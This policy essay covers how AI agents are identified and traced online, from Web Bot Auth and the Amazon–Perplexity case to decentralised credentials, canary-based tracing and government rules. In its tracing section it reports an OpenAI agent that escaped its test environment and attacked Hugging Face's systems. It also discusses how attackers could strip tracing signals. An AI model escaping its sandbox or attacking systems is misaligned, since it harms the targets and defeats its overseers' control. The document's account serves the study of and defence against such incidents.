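Publishers have good reasons to want to know who visits their sites. An AI company can copy an article and use it to answer questions from readers, who may then never see the publisher's page or its advertisements. A publisher can post a file to ask crawlers to stay away, but a crawler can ignore the request or give a false name. Signatures would let the publisher admit a search engine, charge an AI company and block visitors that don't identify themselves.

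Critics worry that few site owners will check keys themselves and that many will leave it to Cloudflare, which keeps its own list of recognised bots and agents. Developers have to apply to join that list, so a start-up's agent could sign every request correctly and still be blocked across a large part of the web.

Cloudflare replies that the protocol is open, that anyone can verify a signature without using its services, and that its customers decide which agents to admit. In October 2025 its engineers proposed a common format for lists of agents and their keys, so that other organisations could publish lists and sites could choose between them.

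That is a good answer as far as the specification goes. Cloudflare cannot change an IETF standard alone, whereas MCP's two lead maintainers can veto any change to theirs. But the IETF does not control Cloudflare's default settings, and many site owners probably never change them. The critics' worry will become much weaker only if sites start using other lists.

### Amazon, Perplexity and agents that don't identify themselves

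Web Bot Auth also relies on the agent's maker wanting to be recognised. In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not enter the Amazon store. Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string that would have shown an agent was active and let Amazon block it.

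Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned the injunction on 4 August. Writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that the user accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's browser and sent back instructions, but did not contact Amazon's servers directly.

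The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, joined Mozilla and others in filing a brief supporting Perplexity in the case. Trade associations for airlines, retailers and news publishers also filed briefs.

Smith limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in the two hacking laws, on the facts of this case, so it does not give agents a right to shop anonymously. Smith also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

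Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The evening before, it had started blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see users' passwords.

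Amazon says outside shopping agents should "operate openly" and respect a store's decision not to take part. That sounds reasonable, but Amazon has a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells its own agentic products and complains that outside agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages.

Perplexity's choice makes sense when agents that identify themselves honestly are likely to be blocked. Better signatures won't change that. Sites would have to offer these agents something in return, such as faster or more reliable service, or someone would have to make identification compulsory.

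### Identity without a central registry

Some engineers don't want to depend on any single company's list or login service. Their designs usually combine two W3C standards. The holder of a decentralised identifier (DID) controls it with a cryptographic key, and others can look up the matching public key. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder, such as "this agent may spend up to $900". Anyone can issue a credential, and the recipient decides which issuers to trust.

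Know Your Agent Operating System (KYA-OS) uses both. Vouched, an identity-verification company, donated it in March 2026 to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that promotes these standards. KYA-OS was the proposal that the W3C community group heard in April, under an earlier name.

For the Lisbon booking, KYA-OS credentials would do much the same job as the delegation tokens South and colleagues proposed. The airline would look up the public keys behind the traveller's credential and the assistant's, check both signatures and confirm that neither credential had been revoked. It would not need a prior arrangement with the assistant's maker or a shared login provider.

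The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) sets out three levels of support for KYA-OS. Companies at the lowest level can keep their existing OpenID Connect identifiers, and full checking of decentralised identifiers begins only at the second. This should make adoption easier, but a company could advertise KYA-OS support while still relying on the same central login services.

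In *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI*, Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) argue that adapting OAuth will not be enough. Like Chan and colleagues, they want each agent to have its own identifier, linked to the agent that created it. They would also add a system for revoking an agent's access everywhere at once. Somebody would have to run that system, or at least agree its rules, so their design still needs shared governance.

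Ethereum's ERC-8004 proposal puts a registry of AI agents on a public blockchain. An agent's owner registers it as a token that points to a description of the agent, while other registries record feedback from users and the results of outside checks. No single company can delete the entry, but the owner can transfer the token, and a buyer could acquire the agent's good reputation with it.

All these designs face the objection that a valid key doesn't show who is responsible for an agent. A key proves that the same party is in control as before, but not that the party is a real company or that anyone could find it after a fraud. A dishonest operator can also abandon one identifier and create another. Naveed Ihsanullah made a similar point about the IETF's plans in July, arguing that because sessions end and credentials expire, an audit is useful only if it can identify who was responsible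 for the agent.

The usual solution is for a trusted organisation to check a passport or company register and sign a credential recording the result. The airline then has to decide which organisations to believe. Decentralised identity gives it more organisations to choose from and makes it easier to drop one that proves careless, but the airline still depends on their checks.

### What an agent's identity reveals about its user

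Stronger identification also reduces the privacy of the person behind the agent. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after the San Francisco meeting, Flanagan (2026) asks why services want to identify agents. They may want to settle liability, offer a better service, keep out attackers or protect their advertising. These purposes require different information, and some may not require identifying the agent. A service can check that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave it.

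Flanagan describes a traveller who asks for a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and allows time for a job interview their employer doesn't know about. Nobody involved in the booking needs all of that information. Ordinary web tracking might show only that the traveller had looked at several airlines, but a chain of delegation records could reveal the reasons for the trip, especially if the same identifier appeared at the airline, the hotel and the clinic.

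Technical measures can reduce the risk. Huang and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which could let an agent prove cryptographically that a fare is within its limit without revealing the limit. Operators could also use different identifiers at different services, but AUDIT's supporters want an agent's actions to be traceable across services, and this would make that harder. A detailed record could help the traveller dispute a $1,400 fare, but it could also reveal the interview to whoever holds the record.

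## The case for governments, and what they are doing

Amazon wanted Perplexity's shopping agent to identify itself but could not force it to. A government could, by passing a law. The firms and open bodies that write agent protocols do not have that power. Whether governments should use it depends on how badly things are likely to go if they don't.

### How a poor standard can win

Chan and colleagues doubt that the market will reliably choose good ID systems for agents. An ID is useful only if others recognize it, so a company with a large existing network can spread its system more easily than a smaller rival with a better one. The company may then benefit from keeping its system incompatible with others. If it stored agents' reputation scores in a form other services couldn't read, a travel agency with a good record there would have to build a new one elsewhere. Restaurants already have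 this problem because they can't move a Yelp profile to Google.

The firms have mostly done the opposite with MCP and A2A, giving both away. The worry applies more to payments and identity, where Google, Visa, Mastercard, and OpenAI with Stripe have each backed a scheme.

A poor standard can also be hard to replace. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which internet addresses they can reach, but the protocol gives them no way to verify that information. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube inside the country accidentally sent out routing information that took the site offline worldwide. Engineers have since produced a version that lets networks verify the information they receive. But a network gains little from adopting it before others do, and Chan and colleagues report that adoption has been slow.

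The BGP example shows that a better version of a protocol achieves little if nobody can get thousands of separate organisations to install it. MCP has much the same problem with its server operators. The example doesn't show that governments write better protocols than open bodies do, since the IETF, an open body, maintains BGP.

Private certification has its own record of failure. TRUSTe, now called TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checking. Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. A lax certifier probably appeals most to companies that would fail a strict one, and anyone who certifies agents will also be tempted to be lax if the companies they inspect pay them. Chan and colleagues suggest outside oversight of certifiers and rules requiring them to disclose their methods. A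 government could provide both without writing any part of a protocol.

They expect good infrastructure to need governments, industry and civil society to work together, and suggest specialised institutions modelled on the IETF. They don't ask governments to write the protocols. The case for compulsion is stronger when an agent has done damage and nobody knows whose agent it was.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

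In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an attack on its systems by an autonomous agent. It contained the attack and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its evaluations, where an agent had escaped its test environment. The two companies identified the source only when their investigations connected. Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the attack traffic that it should contact OpenAI.

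*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to explain why agents are hard to trace. The victim can see the agent's messages, its network traffic and the damage, but not which vendor's model it runs on or whose account it uses. The vendor's logs link every call to an account, but the vendor may be running millions of sessions at once and has no efficient way to find the one that caused the trouble.

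Their solution is to plant a "canary", a distinctive signal, in something the agent will read. Suppose an unknown agent keeps reserving seats on the Lisbon flight and never pays. The airline reports it to an authorised body, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team. That body arranges for the airline's site to show the agent an invented reference code and notes when the agent reads it. The agent passes the page to its model, so the code enters the model vendor's logs. The body then sends the code and a narrow time window to each participating vendor, which searches its own logs. A vendor that finds a match can warn or suspend the account, or give investigators the details.

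Ordinary agents don't have to register in advance or carry their owners' names, and the authorised body doesn't see anyone else's conversations. An agent ID, by contrast, helps only if the agent already had one.

A careful criminal could strip out or rewrite anything that looks like a code before the model sees it, so the authorised body can plant features of meaning and style instead. In a phone scam, for example, the person on the line might sound upset and keep returning to a particular subject. Each feature is common by itself, but few sessions will contain the chosen combination in the same short period. A criminal who removed all such features would also remove information the agent needs to do its work.

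Chocron and colleagues tested the method on synthetic conversations, on web pages and on an agent solving hacking challenges. When nobody filtered the input, they recovered every code they had planted in the conversations and the hacking challenges. The subtler signals were less dependable. These results are for five planted features, with a separate matching threshold in each setting:

| Setting | Traced, no evasion | Traced after targeted rewriting | Unrelated sessions matched by mistake |
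|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Rewriting reduced the method's success most on conversations, because short messages don't repeat their subject in many places as web pages do. In a separate test with nine features, the method still traced 84.7% of rewritten conversations. The rewriting also destroyed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them, so a scammer's agent would struggle to use the messages.

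Mistaken matches are a bigger obstacle to using this as evidence. If 10,000 conversations were under way during the time window, the method would flag about 150 unrelated to the attack at an error rate of 1.5%. Planting nine features and requiring six of them to match cuts the error rate to 0.2%, or about 20 conversations, but the method then finds only 79% of the conversations that were part of the attack. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a ranked list for people to review.

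The method also relies on vendors keeping logs and searching them honestly. If the attacker's vendor won't take part, outsiders can't search the logs that contain the signal. If all the other vendors find nothing, that would reveal little, because the attacker might instead be running a model on private machines, which the method doesn't cover.

A law could require vendors to keep logs for a set period and answer authorised requests. This is probably the clearest job for a government in this field, since a foundation can't force a company to search its records on behalf of a stranger. But the law would apply only to vendors within that government's jurisdiction.

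### The American approach

The US government has mostly relied on advice. In February 2026, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warned of "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" if agents proved unreliable or couldn't work with other systems.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out three strands of work:

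- **Industry standards.** NIST brings companies together, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines. It also works to maintain American leadership in international standards bodies.
- **Open protocols.** NIST tries to remove barriers that stop agent protocols working together, while the National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source projects.
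- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity and develops tests of their security.

NIST describes the standards themselves as "industry-led", so it plans to fill gaps and test security while companies do most of the drafting.

Its more detailed work is on identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demonstration of how an organisation can identify its agents, limit their access, link them to particular users and log what they do. NIST would build the demonstration in its laboratories with commercially available products and publish a practice guide.

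Most of the listed components, including MCP, OAuth and OpenID Connect, come from other organisations. So do SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across several systems. NIST would also apply its own guidelines on digital identity and on protecting tokens from theft. The list has no protocol for handing tasks from one agent to another, such as A2A, though Booth and colleagues invited suggestions.

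The project would start with agents that a company controls and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later. This excludes the Lisbon booking, because the airline controls neither the assistant nor the travel agency's agent. The OpenID Foundation had already concluded that existing standards work best within one organisation. Starting there is sensible if NIST wants a guide that companies could use soon, but it postpones the part of the problem where outside help would be most useful.

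The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session on 10 November (Galluzzo, 2026). Nine months after publication, the demonstration was still "planned", which suggests that this process is slow, as the IETF's is.

In the meantime, NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, tells organisations to stop people sharing their passwords with agents. Each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system operating it. Its tokens should expire quickly and allow only what the task needs. The post also warns against asking for human approval too often, because people soon click "allow" without thinking.

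NIST is more cautious about agents that act for consumers. A business has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent, and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer if they share a password. The post describes the FIDO Alliance's work on tying agents to users as at an early stage. It also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that would carry authority along a chain of agents and narrow it at each handover. The airline would need something like this to check a traveller's $900 limit. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series on 27 October.

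None of this binds a company, and neither does *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with two federal security agencies, NSA and CISA. It lists ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and covers agents that break out of their operator's controls without instruction, as OpenAI's did. The practices include coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had been following them in July, they might have connected their investigations sooner, but only after OpenAI had worked out whom its agent was attacking.

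PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, acknowledged in August that federal agencies themselves have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity. Agencies could make suppliers follow NIST's advice by writing it into their contracts, without a new law from Congress.

### Binding law in America and Europe

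Courts can already hold a company responsible for its AI system. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

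Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, discuss both cases and consider courts too slow for the number of agents now in use. They also argue that MCP and A2A leave the main legal question open. A protocol can show that a system authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the person who gave the authority had the right to give it. They propose a registry that ties each AI system to at least one identified legal person.

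That would have helped Hugging Face only if OpenAI had registered the agent and the agent had shown its registration during the attack. The registry would also have to handle short-lived agents, which NIST notes are common. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own architecture, so their claim that economies will need something like it deserves some caution. But they identify a real legal gap, since a valid token from the travel agency wouldn't settle a lawsuit over the traveller's consent.

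European law imposes firmer duties, but neither the AI Act nor the Digital Markets Act creates an agent ID. The AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. A provider can meet this duty without revealing who owns the agent, although Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could come to use identifiers as part of compliance. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to open up to competitors. It doesn't prescribe a common protocol for agents, and Chan and colleagues leave open whether similar rules could apply to them. A European airline may have to tell a customer that its booking assistant is an AI system, but neither law entitles the airline to know whose agent is buying a ticket.

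### China's protocols and firms

Chinese developers have written alternatives to the American protocols while also using the originals. The Agent Network Protocol, an open-source project that began in China, does much the same job as A2A but builds in W3C's decentralised identifiers. In 2025, researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications proposed the Agent Collaboration Protocols, which cover registration, discovery and access to tools, and so overlap with both MCP and A2A. Alipay, Ant Group's payment service, used MCP itself, releasing a server that year through which agents can handle payments.

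Ant Group's gold membership of the AAIF fits this pattern. It brings little control, but it suggests that a large Chinese company expects MCP and A2A to matter to its business. It doesn't show that the Chinese government has accepted them, and Ant could also support a Chinese standard. Staff from Huawei, Alibaba and the state-owned China Mobile also helped to present the IETF's agent proposal in July, so Chinese companies are, for now, putting effort into international standards.

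The Chinese state has focused more visibly on identifying people. Its rules for a national online identity service took effect in July 2025. The service lets people prove who they are to a website without giving it their name or identity number. It is officially voluntary and was designed for people, but a government that runs such a service could later require agents to be linked to it.

### What could go wrong with government rules

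A law can preserve a weak design just as a market can. If a government had made MCP compulsory in the spring of 2026, the law would have required sessions, which the protocol's maintainers dropped in July. Guidance carries less of this risk, because NIST can revise it and a company can do something better without breaking the law. But companies can also ignore guidance, and those with the most to hide are the most likely to do so.

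Legislators could instead require a result and leave the method open. American law gives consumers the right to dispute fraudulent credit card transactions, which Chan and colleagues cite as a precedent for government help in reversing agents' actions. A similar law could make sellers refund any purchase they can't show the customer authorised. Airlines would then have a strong reason to demand proof of delegation, and the IETF, FIDO and the card companies could compete to supply it. Small sellers might respond by refusing agents altogether, so the rule would need to start with large purchases or large companies.

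National rules could also split the market. An airline that had to support separate American, European and Chinese identity systems would pass on the cost, and a small travel agency might be unable to support them all. NIST's stated aim of "cementing U.S. dominance" won't encourage other governments to adopt its work. Governments could more easily agree to cite the same international standards, and NIST's reliance on OAuth and OpenID Connect makes that possible. They would still have to agree on whose identity checks to accept, because an American airline may be able to read a credential from a Chinese identity provider and still not trust it.

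Compulsory IDs carry the most serious risk. A state that could read every agent's ID could track its citizens' travel, medical appointments and political interests. As a safeguard, Chan and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that would disclose an owner's identity much as internet providers hand over customer records in a criminal investigation. Chocron and colleagues' tracing method needs no ID. They want vendors to accept tracing requests only from authorised bodies, record each one and review it before acting.

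Much then depends on who authorises the request. A signal that identifies a scammer could also identify a journalist whose agent collects documents from a ministry's website. Under the proposed rules, the vendor would not tell the journalist about the request. Requiring a court order would help where judges are independent of the police, but would do very little elsewhere. Vendors could also delete their logs after a few days, which would protect the journalist but leave less time to trace a real attack.
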